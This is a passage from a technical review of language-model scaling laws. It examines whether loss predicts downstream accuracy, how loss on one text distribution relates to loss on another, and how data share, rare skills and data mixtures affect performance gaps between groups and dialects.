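Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give the most sceptical count, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from the over-training study by Gadre and colleagues and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance was close to linear in a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

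Loss may still be informative for the remaining 61%. Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped improvement as a breakthrough because it is hard to extrapolate, but Held and colleagues fit this kind of curve. Lourie and colleagues also relate performance to the loss on a general collection of text, while Held and colleagues use the loss on the answers themselves.

Their comparison of two training collections is harder to explain away. When they plotted performance on HellaSwag against loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve. When they used loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 loss to code loss reversed which training collection looked better. They also found that a task could scale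 cleanly in one study and erratically in another. In one case, the likely reason was that the models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend.

Held and colleagues reply that most such irregularities come from prompt formats and metrics, and that a suitable protocol restores predictability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, also defend predictability, but they drop the loss step. They rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, call the result Q, and fit

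−log Q = A / C^α

where C is compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. With 130 training runs and twelve benchmarks, they predicted models that used up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The direct law was off by 2.0% on average, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method, in which an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

Since −log Q is a power law, dividing the comparison's value by the baseline's would give a relative exponent for accuracy, but the earlier difficulties would remain. Wrongly labelled questions can keep accuracy below 100%, which adds a floor to −log Q similar to the irreducible loss. Krajewski and colleagues also fit only runs that score at least 5 points above guessing, and they find that reliable extrapolation starts beyond a threshold that differs from task to task. A group of questions on which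 accuracy is still at guessing level would therefore have no usable curve. Their direct law also missed by 5.6 points on average on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which is more than enough to hide a modest gap.

Better protocols seem to restore much of the link between loss and capability, but they do not make it dependable everywhere. Lourie and colleagues had limited their claim to current practice. A later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), maintains that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. It still relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even when their size or architecture differs. The 85 models that Held and colleagues trained on each collection of text meet this condition, but models from different developers generally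 do not.

Patel and colleagues found that loss can be a poor guide to capability among models with different post-training. They compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A combination of finer statistics, such as how highly each model ranked the next token of a worked solution, reached 0.81. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift performance substantially with no change in pretraining compute. Held and colleagues leave the effect of post-training on relative scaling to future work, so a gap that closes among their base models may remain in products built on such models.

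### Whose measure of quality

Accuracy can be scored against an answer key, but much of what people want from a language model can't be, which strengthens Diaz and Madaio's doubts about using one metric for everyone. They distinguish the quality that matters to a group of people, which nobody can observe directly, from the metric used to estimate it. A predictive keyboard could be judged by how fast people write, how many suggestions they accept or how much they edit afterwards, and the best choice may differ between informal messages and professional letters. People from different demographic groups also disagree about which posts count as hate speech, so a larger test set doesn't settle whose labels a model should match.

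Complaints about unequal performance usually rest on a single metric applied to everyone, as when a study finds more speech-recognition errors for one group of speakers. Diaz and Madaio go further. They expect conflicts over the metric itself to become more likely with scale, because larger datasets include more communities.

Their objection does not affect the measurements by Held and colleagues. A finding that models predict Nigerian English less well than American English, and that the ratio of the losses grows with compute, would hold whatever Nigerian users value. But the objection does undermine the inference that equal loss means equal service. A model might predict a community's writing very well and still give its members answers they find useless or offensive, or it might serve them well in a variety of English they don't write themselves. Held and colleagues acknowledge that the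 connection between language-modelling loss and usefulness is not well studied. This limitation matters most for their work on varieties of English, where they measure only loss.

Diaz and Madaio suggest that affected communities could help choose the metric on the vertical axis of a scaling plot. Each community could then see whether larger models serve it better by its own standard, but comparing the rates of improvement would be difficult. Changing units does not change a relative exponent, but taking the square root of an error measure halves that measure's exponent. Two communities with different metrics would have to agree on how to put them on a common scale before anyone could say which was benefiting faster.

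## The case for a fixed relation between distributions

Some researchers hold that a model's loss on one kind of text largely determines its loss on every other kind. If so, plotting loss on court opinions against loss on web pages for models of different sizes should give points close to a single curve. A developer who knows the curve can estimate a model's loss on court opinions from its loss on web pages. The curve's shape also determines whether the gap between the two losses closes as models grow.

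### A constant offset

Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and tested them on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl as well. The loss on the other texts fell with the loss on WebText2, at a "roughly constant offset". They also compared fully trained models of various sizes with a single large model at successive points in its training. The loss on other texts depended almost entirely on the loss on WebText2, regardless of how a model had reached it.

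If the losses on two distributions differ by a constant amount, the ratio between them grows as both losses fall. The fitted law for model size in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives a loss on WebText2 of 4.02 nats at a million parameters and 2.38 at a billion. If the loss on books is 0.30 nats higher at both sizes (an invented figure), the ratio of the books loss to the WebText2 loss rises from 1.07 to 1.13.

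The paper's descriptions of the offset don't quite agree. In a figure caption, Kaplan and colleagues describe it as growing very slowly, but in the main text they report that the losses on all the test sets follow power laws with nearly identical exponents. With exactly equal exponents, the offset in the example would shrink from 0.30 to 0.18. To keep it constant, the exponent for books would have to be about 0.069, against 0.076 for WebText2. These exponents are "nearly identical" for most purposes, but the ratio of the books loss to the WebText2 loss would grow by about 1.6% with each tenfold increase in model size.

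### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a similar regularity in image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, they plotted each model's accuracy on a different set of images against its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. They rescaled both axes with a probit transform, which maps proportions between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation. Neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line. Increasing model size, training time or the number of training images of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it.

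The line differed from the diagonal of equal accuracy, so models could improve on both sets while a gap remained. A model above the line does better on the shifted images than its ordinary accuracy predicts. This excess is called effective robustness, and few methods produce it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that most techniques for making models robust gave no protection against natural changes in the data. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but fell far short of closing the gaps.

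The regularity also has exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on another dataset followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data tend to do worse on the shifted data.

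### Predicting one loss from another

For language models, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, replaced the straight line with a shifted power law:

L_test = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

L_train is a model's loss on text like its training data, and L_test is the same model's loss on some other distribution. E_train and E_test are the lowest values these losses would ever reach, and K and κ (kappa) are constants fitted to each pair of distributions. Because E_test is the limit for models trained on this particular data, it is usually higher than the entropy of the test text. On HellaSwag, for example, the estimated E_test is 2.12 nats per token for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder, a collection of code.

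The meaning of κ follows from substituting a scaling law for the training loss. If the reducible training loss is aC^(−β_train), then

L_test − E_test = K × (aC^(−β_train))^κ = Ka^κ × C^(−κβ_train)

The reducible test loss is therefore also a power law in compute, and its exponent β_test equals κβ_train. So κ is the ratio of the two scaling exponents, β_test / β_train. With the training distribution as the baseline, the relative exponent of the reducible losses is

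Δβ = β_train − β_test = (1 − κ)β_train

The reducible loss falls faster on the test distribution than on the training distribution if κ is above 1, and more slowly if κ is below 1. In the second case, the ratio of test to training reducible loss keeps growing. Either way, one loss predicts the other exactly, so a fixed relation between two distributions is compatible with both convergence and divergence.

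Kaplan's constant offset is the special case in which K and κ are both 1 and the law reduces to L_test = L_train + (E_test − E_train).

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a κ below 1 as giving "increasing returns", meaning that each further nat of training loss removed lowers the test loss by more nats. The test loss still falls more slowly in proportional terms. If K = 1 and κ = 0.5, then as the reducible training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the reducible test loss falls from 1.00 to 0.71, or 0.59 nats per nat of training loss. When the training loss halves again to 0.25, the test loss falls to 0.50, or 0.83 nats per nat. Over both steps, the training loss falls by three quarters and the test loss by half.

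### The experiments and the 20-fold extrapolation

The experiments used six training collections, ranging from web pages with little or no code to StarCoder, which is all code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and budgets between 2 × 10^17 and about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs. To test whether the fitted curves held at larger scale, they then trained one model of 3.3 billion parameters per collection at 10^21 FLOPs, about 20 times the largest budget used in the fits.

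Brandfonbrener and colleagues first compared models trained on different collections, pairing those with the same number of parameters and tokens and measuring each on its own kind of text. κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Both extremes come from the same pair, StarCoder and SlimPajama (a general mixture of text), taken in opposite directions. Loss on code therefore has the larger exponent, by about an eighth. These values of κ are close enough to 1 for the curves to look almost straight, but they found that straight lines extrapolated substantially worse.

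κ varied much more when one set of models was tested on several benchmarks. The table uses the constants fitted for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, where the training loss has a floor of 1.97. The training loss falls from 3.47 to 2.47, so its reducible part (the amount above the floor) falls by two thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5.

| Test | κ | Floor | Test loss at training loss 3.47 | Test loss at training loss 2.47 | Fall in reducible test loss |
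|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.08 | 2.12 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 69% |
| MMLU, science and maths subjects | 0.53 | 1.41 | 4.32 | 3.04 | 44% |
| ARC-Easy (simple school science) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 5.49 | 3.72 | 33% |

ARC-Easy has by far the smallest exponent. On the fitted curves, its reducible loss diverges from HellaSwag's, with the ratio rising from 3.8 to 8.3, but the total losses converge, with the ratio falling from 1.54 to 1.45, because most of HellaSwag's remaining loss is its floor. ARC-Easy's floor of 0.07 also looks too low, since reaching it would require a model to predict the exact wording of each answer with near certainty, without seeing the options. A higher floor would raise the fitted κ.

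The extrapolation worked well on the training collections and less consistently on the benchmarks. In one test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a full set of results for FineWeb-Edu and only eight small models trained on a second collection to predict how the 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on that second collection would do. The better of their two methods missed the test loss by 1.2% on HellaSwag, 2.8% on the humanities subjects of MMLU, 6.4% on its science subjects and 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Fitting a curve to compute alone gave errors of 1.7%, 4.4%, 5.9% and 14.3%, respectively. Knowing the loss on another distribution usually helps, but an error of several per cent is larger than many of the gaps under study. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that most failures come from poor estimates of the floors.

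The method was better at translating a whole scaling law to a new collection. With eight models trained on the new collection, the translated law explained about 99% of the variation among all 88, nearly as much as a law fitted to the full set. A law fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the collection. The eight runs are still necessary because nobody can assume the constants in advance. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024), separate fits for each subject domain and language direction gave curves that had similar shapes but did not match.

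### What determines the line

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe, so they could not tell what the curve depends on. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the setup at a time. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) from their own runs and from published models. For each configuration, they plotted the checkpoints' loss on one text against their loss on others. If the new checkpoints stayed on the old curve after a change, the change had not affected the relation, however much it improved the models.

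Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from the Pile, a widely used mixture of text, shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, while model size, context length (how much text a model can take into account), the learning rate and its schedule had almost none. Architecture also had little effect, even in a comparison of transformers such as Llama with Mamba, a state-space model that compresses earlier text into a running summary instead of looking back at every token.

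Some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters, after roughly 8 billion tokens, show how the effects compare.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
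| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

The models trained on C4 and on the Pile have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu. With either architecture, the C4 models are better on HellaSwag and the Pile models are better on MMLU. The choice of training data therefore affects the direction of the gap between distributions as well as its size.

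"Little effect" here means little compared with this large effect of the data. The two FineWeb-Edu models have the same loss on their own kind of text, yet Llama's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 higher, a difference of 9%. An older comparison, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), found larger differences between architectures. It reports that most of the designs it covers scale differently in pretraining than on later language tasks. Performer, a transformer variant with a cheaper attention mechanism, lagged behind the standard transformer in pretraining and seemed to lag further on the tasks. Those tasks were scored by performance instead of loss, which may account for part of the disagreement. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention an exception, a training method that gradually adds layers to a model and changes how its perplexity translates into accuracy.

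### Whether model size can still shift a gap

Model size can change relative performance even if it does not shift the curve. A larger model has a lower training loss, so it sits further along the curve, where the gap is different unless the curve happens to keep it constant. This movement along the curve is enough to support most claims that gaps change with scale.

On a stricter reading, the training loss alone determines the test loss, so a large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot must have the same gaps whenever their training losses are equal. This conflicts with Held and colleagues' report that model size and training data have separate effects on the gaps between varieties of English.

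The law of Brandfonbrener and colleagues assumes the strict reading. It multiplies the exponents for parameters and data by the same κ, so the compute-optimal model size is the same for every distribution. Their separate fits give some reason to doubt that one κ suits both exponents, since StarCoder's exponent is 1.10 times FineWeb-Edu's for parameters but only 1.02 times for data. The agreement on optimal size also depends on the formula. With their own, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.51 for StarCoder and 0.52 for FineWeb-Edu. With the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponents are 0.45 and 0.50. Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that the invariance may not hold for other pairs of datasets.

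The evidence of Mayilvahanan and colleagues is too coarse to settle the matter. For model size, they fit no curves and rely on points visibly lining up in plots of average losses, where a 1% shift in a gap would be hard to see. Results on individual tests can also scatter widely. Among the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the model with 365 million parameters had a loss 0.08 higher on FineWeb-Edu and 1.28 higher on MMLU than the model with 417 million. A smooth curve with constants like those above would allow a far smaller rise on MMLU. Their own models are also small, and they acknowledge that larger ones could behave differently, though they think it unlikely. Most plausibly, a common curve accounts for most of the variation, and model size and data each cause small deviations from it. These deviations matter little for predicting benchmark losses, but they may be as large as the gaps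 between dialects.

### A parallel from time series

In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of relation in models that forecast sequences of numbers, such as electricity demand or road traffic. They trained transformers with 1,000 to 100 million parameters on about 17 billion data points, then tested them on two benchmarks from outside the training data. On logarithmic axes, the two benchmarks' scaling lines were roughly parallel, and Yao and colleagues concluded that the gains from scale follow a "fixed proportional relationship" across distributions. This corresponds to a Δβ of zero, not to Kaplan's constant difference.

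The case for a fixed relation is weaker between familiar and unfamiliar time series. Negative log-likelihood, the counterpart of a language model's loss, improved in parallel on both as models and compute grew, but more training data improved it more on familiar series. Average percentage error improved more on unfamiliar series with increases in model size, compute and training data. Doubling the training data cuts this error to an estimated level of about 90% of its previous value on unfamiliar series and 97% on familiar ones, so the ratio between them shrinks by 7% with each doubling. Ratios of log-likelihoods are also less reliable here than for text, because changing the units of a continuous quantity adds a constant to the loss, which changes the ratio.

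Architecture mattered more for these forecasting models than it did in *LLMs on the Line*. Moirai, which has several specialised components, beat a plain transformer of the same general type on familiar data at every size. On unfamiliar data, its advantage shrank as the models grew, until the plain transformer overtook it.

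## Why some distributions improve faster than others

A curve that links two losses lets a developer predict one from the other, but it does not explain why one kind of text gains more from scale. One obvious possible explanation is training share, the fraction of the training data that comes from a given group or domain. Held and colleagues report that the slopes for varieties of English correlate with the sizes of their online populations, which seems consistent with this explanation. But a small share can leave a group behind by a constant factor without slowing its improvement.

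### A group's own data and everyone's data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for a model's error on one group, g:

R_g = σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the number from all groups, and δ is the floor. The constants σ² and τ² set the size of the two data terms. Rolf and colleagues motivate the form with a linear model in which two groups share the same weights but have different intercepts. Every example helps estimate the weights, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept. In text, a dialect's spellings might correspond to the intercept, and the grammar that all dialects share might correspond to the weights.

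If the group's training share is a, then n_g = an, and the law becomes

R_g − δ = σ²a^(−p) × n^(−p) + τ²n^(−q)

The share appears only in the coefficient of the first term. If p = q, both terms fall at the same rate, and a smaller share raises the whole line without tilting it. If p and q differ, the slope at any point is an average of the two, weighted by the current size of each term:

local exponent = (p × own-data term + q × all-data term) / (own-data term + all-data term)

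A small share enlarges the own-data term and so pulls the local exponent towards p, but never beyond it.

In this example, one group supplies 90% of the data and the other 10%. Both groups have σ² = τ² = 1 and no floor. Total data is expressed as a multiple of the smallest dataset.

| Total data | p = 0.5, q = 0.25: 90% group | 10% group | Ratio | p = 0.25, q = 0.5: 90% group | 10% group | Ratio |
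|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 4.16 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.78 | 1.37 |
| 10^2 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.56 |
| 10^4 | 0.111 | 0.132 | 1.19 | 0.113 | 0.188 | 1.67 |
| 10^6 | 0.0327 | 0.0348 | 1.06 | 0.0335 | 0.0572 | 1.71 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |

When p is greater than q, the own-data term shrinks faster than the other term. The remaining error is increasingly error that both groups share, so the ratio converges to 1. When p is less than q, the own-data term shrinks more slowly and the ratio grows. The absolute difference shrinks in both cases because it is proportional to n^(−p). With a shared floor of δ = 0.5, the ratio of total errors in the second case would fall from 1.30 to 1.12 over the first three rows instead of growing.

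If a group's share determined its exponent instead, the ratio would grow by the same percentage with every hundredfold increase in data, without limit. Under the subgroup law, its growth slows from 14% over the first hundredfold increase to 7% over the second and 3% over the third, and the ratio levels off at 9^0.25, which is the ratio of the two shares raised to the power p. The two patterns are indistinguishable over a short range of training data, such as the range of about a factor of ten covered by the compute-optimal models among the 255. Over such a range, shared exponents would also produce a correlation between population and slope, provided that p is below q.

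Rolf and colleagues estimated the exponents for each group in five classification datasets. In the three datasets without images, p was below q for every group. For ratings of history books on Goodreads, for example, p was 0.07 and q was 0.37. For photographs of animals and vehicles, total data had no detectable effect once the fit included each group's own data.

The exponents also differed between groups. In a task that predicts income from census records, p was 0.02 for women and 0.21 for men. Under the law, differences in the groups' shares of the data cannot by themselves produce this gap. But with an exponent of 0.02, ten times the data lowers the term by only 4%, so the term is hard to distinguish from a floor. Consistent with this, the fit gave women a floor of almost zero and men a floor of 0.16. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the estimates literally, since a range of parameters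 can fit the same data.

### Rare skills and rare facts

A group's share of the training data matters, but so does how often individual skills and facts appear. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model in 2023. As *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, a network learns many separate skills, or quanta, whose frequencies follow a power law, and the smooth scaling curve is the sum of many small jumps.

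Suppose the k-th most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.24), where the exponent is the one Michaud and colleagues measured in one language model. A model that has learned the K most common skills still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to K^(−0.24). If K grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the reducible loss falls as a power law with exponent 0.24.

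A test distribution that relies more on rare skills will have a lower exponent. If the skills keep the same order but their frequencies in the test text follow k^(−1.12), the exponent is 0.12, and the ratio of the two reducible losses grows by 32% each time K grows tenfold. This difference in slope is real and continues until the model has learned all the skills.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a different case, in which a group needs its own skills and simply supplies less data. The paper studies a small linear network that learns several regression tasks at once. Each task has features of decreasing importance, and the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's importance. In the main experiments, the importance of a task's j-th feature is proportional to 1/j².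 The table applies this rule to two tasks, one 16 times as common as the other. An error of 1 means the network has learned nothing about the task.

| Width | Features kept: common task | Features kept: rare task | Error: common task | Error: rare task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.392 | 1.000 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.173 | 1.000 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.392 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.071 | 0.240 | 3.4 |
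| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 3.9 |

At first, widening the network improves only the common task, and the gap grows. The gap narrows abruptly when the network begins to represent the first feature of the rare task, then settles near a ratio of 4, the square root of 16, as the two errors fall in parallel. An experiment could therefore find divergence, convergence or a constant gap, depending on the widths tested. Frequency determines when progress on the rare task begins and how far behind it stays. The slopes differ lastingly only if one task's importance is spread over more features than the other's. Huang and colleagues treat this spread as a measure of a task's complexity.

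Extra training does not necessarily make up for a model's small size, because a small model's loss levels off above the lowest achievable value even with unlimited text. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this limit to interference. Training on a rare example adjusts a small network's weights, but updates from common tasks undo the adjustment before the next rare example arrives. A larger network fits the common tasks almost completely, so they produce only weak updates and the network retains more of what it learned from the rare example.

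Huang and colleagues tested this account on OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial three-token tasks, comparison and modular addition, into ordinary text, using arbitrary tokens to stand for numbers. They used artificial tasks because it is hard to count how often a natural skill occurs in a corpus. The rarest setting had one example in every ten training batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies, and they also solved examples that had not appeared in training. The researchers then kept the overall frequency of the comparison task fixed but grouped its examples into bunches with longer gaps between bunches. The loss on the task rose, as the account predicts if models forget between encounters. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text also overlapped with the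 direction that improves the task, while in a billion-parameter model they were almost independent of it.

Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention the relevant entity. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), they also found that each tenfold increase in size within the BLOOM model family added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy on rare facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), however, concludes that improvements tend to concentrate on frequent facts.

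Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked the answers against bibliographic databases. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α log P + β log S + γ)))

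where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants. S is a stand-in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the developers don't disclose. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across the four model families and for 74% to 94% within each.

This formula adds a term for model size to a term for topic frequency, so a less familiar topic has the same curve as a familiar one, shifted towards larger models. Near the midpoint, ten times the parameters raise quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times the publications raise it by about 0.08 across families. By these figures, a model ten times larger would do equally well on a topic with about 600 times fewer publications.

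The formula has no term that lets frequency change the effect of size, so it gives every topic the same slope. The gap in quality between two topics still rises and then falls as models grow, but this happens with any S-shaped curve and is not evidence that the slopes differ.

### Transfer and interference between groups

A group's own data matter less when a model can learn more of what it needs from other data. In the subgroup law, σ = 0 would mean that a model can learn everything it needs from other data, and τ = 0 that it can learn nothing from them. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) fitted a "transfer gap", a term for how well pretraining on one distribution prepares a model for another, and found that it varied significantly between datasets.

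In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's accuracy on a group depends on fine-tuning data from that group. They fine-tuned image and text classifiers on 11 mixtures of two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. In the three real-world datasets, accuracy on a group was 0 to 14 points higher when all the data came from that group than when none did. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none of them.

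Three common explanations failed to predict these differences: how rare the group was in pretraining, how poorly the pretrained model performed on it, and how unevenly its examples were split between the classes. For example, patients with support devices appeared in less than a fifth of the pretraining images, yet adding more images of them did not reduce the model's loss on that group.

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis. A pretrained model converts each input into an internal vector, and they expect a group's share of the training data to matter only if the model places the groups' vectors in different regions. They prove a limited version: if the two groups' vectors have nearly the same distribution within each class, retraining the last layer on a different mixture of groups can barely change either group's accuracy. In their experiments, sensitivity to share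 correlated with the distance between the groups' vectors, but they describe the evidence for a causal link as preliminary. The hypothesis explains how much changing a group's share matters at one dataset size, but not whether the effect grows with scale.

Data from other sources can also do more than substitute for a group's own data. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared 52 published models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters whose developers disclose the makeup of their training data. They sorted the data into eight domains and estimated how each domain changes the benefit of additional tokens on 11 benchmarks. Mathematical text had a strong positive effect on programming tests, while books and encyclopedias had a negative one. Code also seemed to help more alongside mathematical or scientific text than their separate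 contributions would suggest.

Topical similarity did not explain these synergies. In a comparison of document embeddings, code was less similar to mathematics (0.31) than web pages were to books (0.50), even though web pages and books showed no synergy. This suggests that a developer can't choose helpful data by topical similarity alone. It does not refute Alloula and colleagues, who measure distance inside the trained model and ask when one group's data can replace another's.

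The estimates come from models that other people trained for other purposes. The training mixtures cover eight domains, but two underlying directions account for 95% of the variation in them, so it is hard to separate the effects of, say, books and scientific papers. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore describe the coefficients as associations. They also convert each benchmark's scores into ranks and spread these along a normal curve before fitting, so the coefficients are not exponents of the loss itself.

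Model size can affect a gap even when the groups' shares of the data are equal. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, applied to randomly projected inputs. In this theory, amplification means that one model trained on both groups has a larger gap in error than two models trained separately. It can occur even with equal shares, and it depends on the number of parameters and the number of input features per training example. The theory concerns linear models and may not apply to language models. If it did, enlarging a model on a fixed dataset would be more likely to change a gap in this way than compute-optimal training, which keeps the ratio of parameters to tokens roughly constant.

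### What a change of data mixture can do

Under the subgroup law, giving each group in the first table half of the data closes the gap at every scale. When p is below q, this lowers the smaller group's error by 21% and raises the larger group's by 8% at the smallest dataset size. With 10,000 times as much data, the fall is 31% and the rise is 14%. Equal shares keep the ratio of the two errors constant as the data grows, even though neither exponent has changed.

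Equal shares may not be best for the average user. Rolf and colleagues show that if all groups have the same exponents and σ², average error is lowest when each group's training share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). For p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. Matching the training data to the population therefore gives minorities too little data even to minimize average error, because a group's first examples reduce error more than later ones do.

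The experiments varied each group's share of the training data while keeping the dataset size fixed. On the animal and vehicle photographs, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. On skin images, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Away from these extremes, average error hardly changed, though each group's error could change considerably. Developers therefore have some room to narrow a gap between groups without raising average error much.

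A developer who can't collect more data can reweight the existing data. Importance weighting makes each example from an under-represented group count for more. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. On the two image datasets, group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than sampling their examples more often did. Importance weighting had little effect on two of the other datasets and made results worse on Goodreads. Both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent, and their advantage shrank as the groups' shares of the data approached the best allocation. Reweighting seems to partly compensate for a poor mixture.

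Predicting the right mixture in advance is difficult. Rolf and colleagues fitted their law to a pilot sample of 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose each genre's share of larger datasets. The chosen shares gave a lower worst-group error than equal or population shares, without raising the average error. Yet for a dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82% across ten pilot samples. More data from the wrong source can also reduce performance. Leaving the largest study in the skin-image collection out of training improved performance on the other studies, even though it supplied over 40% of the training images.

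Huang and colleagues suggest that making a rare skill more frequent in a language model's training data may be more efficient than enlarging the model. In the table above, if the rare task were a quarter as common as the other instead of a sixteenth, a network of width 3 would be enough to learn the rare task's first feature. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) instead stores rarely needed knowledge in separate memory banks. Small models with these banks matched ordinary models with twice as many parameters.

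Most of these experiments show a change in the level of performance. The allocation tests by Rolf and colleagues and those by Alloula and colleagues compare mixtures at one dataset size, so they cannot show whether the mixture changes the rate of improvement with scale. The insertion experiments with OLMo models show that frequency changes how large a model must be to learn a task. Some earlier formulas for choosing a data mixture keep the scaling exponents fixed, so the mixture can change only the level.

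Hamidieh and colleagues make the clearest claim of a changed slope. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they estimate a data exponent of 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture and 0.18 for those trained without code. Ten times the tokens would then cut the reducible loss by 65% with the full mixture and by 34% without code. This comparison is stronger than the rest of their survey because the models without code came from deliberate ablations. But model size and training data rise together across their 52 models, and they report that the best estimate of the data exponent can vary tenfold with almost no change in the quality of the fit.

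They also trained new models on the mixtures that their law predicted would be best and worst for three tests. The losses are in bits per byte.

| Test | Parameters | Predicted best mixture | Predicted worst mixture | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.503 | 0.393 | 1.35 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 1.058 | 0.337 | 1.47 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.935 | 0.156 | 1.09 |
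| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.591 | 0.189 | 1.13 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.551 | 0.038 | 1.025 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.365 | 0.041 | 1.031 |

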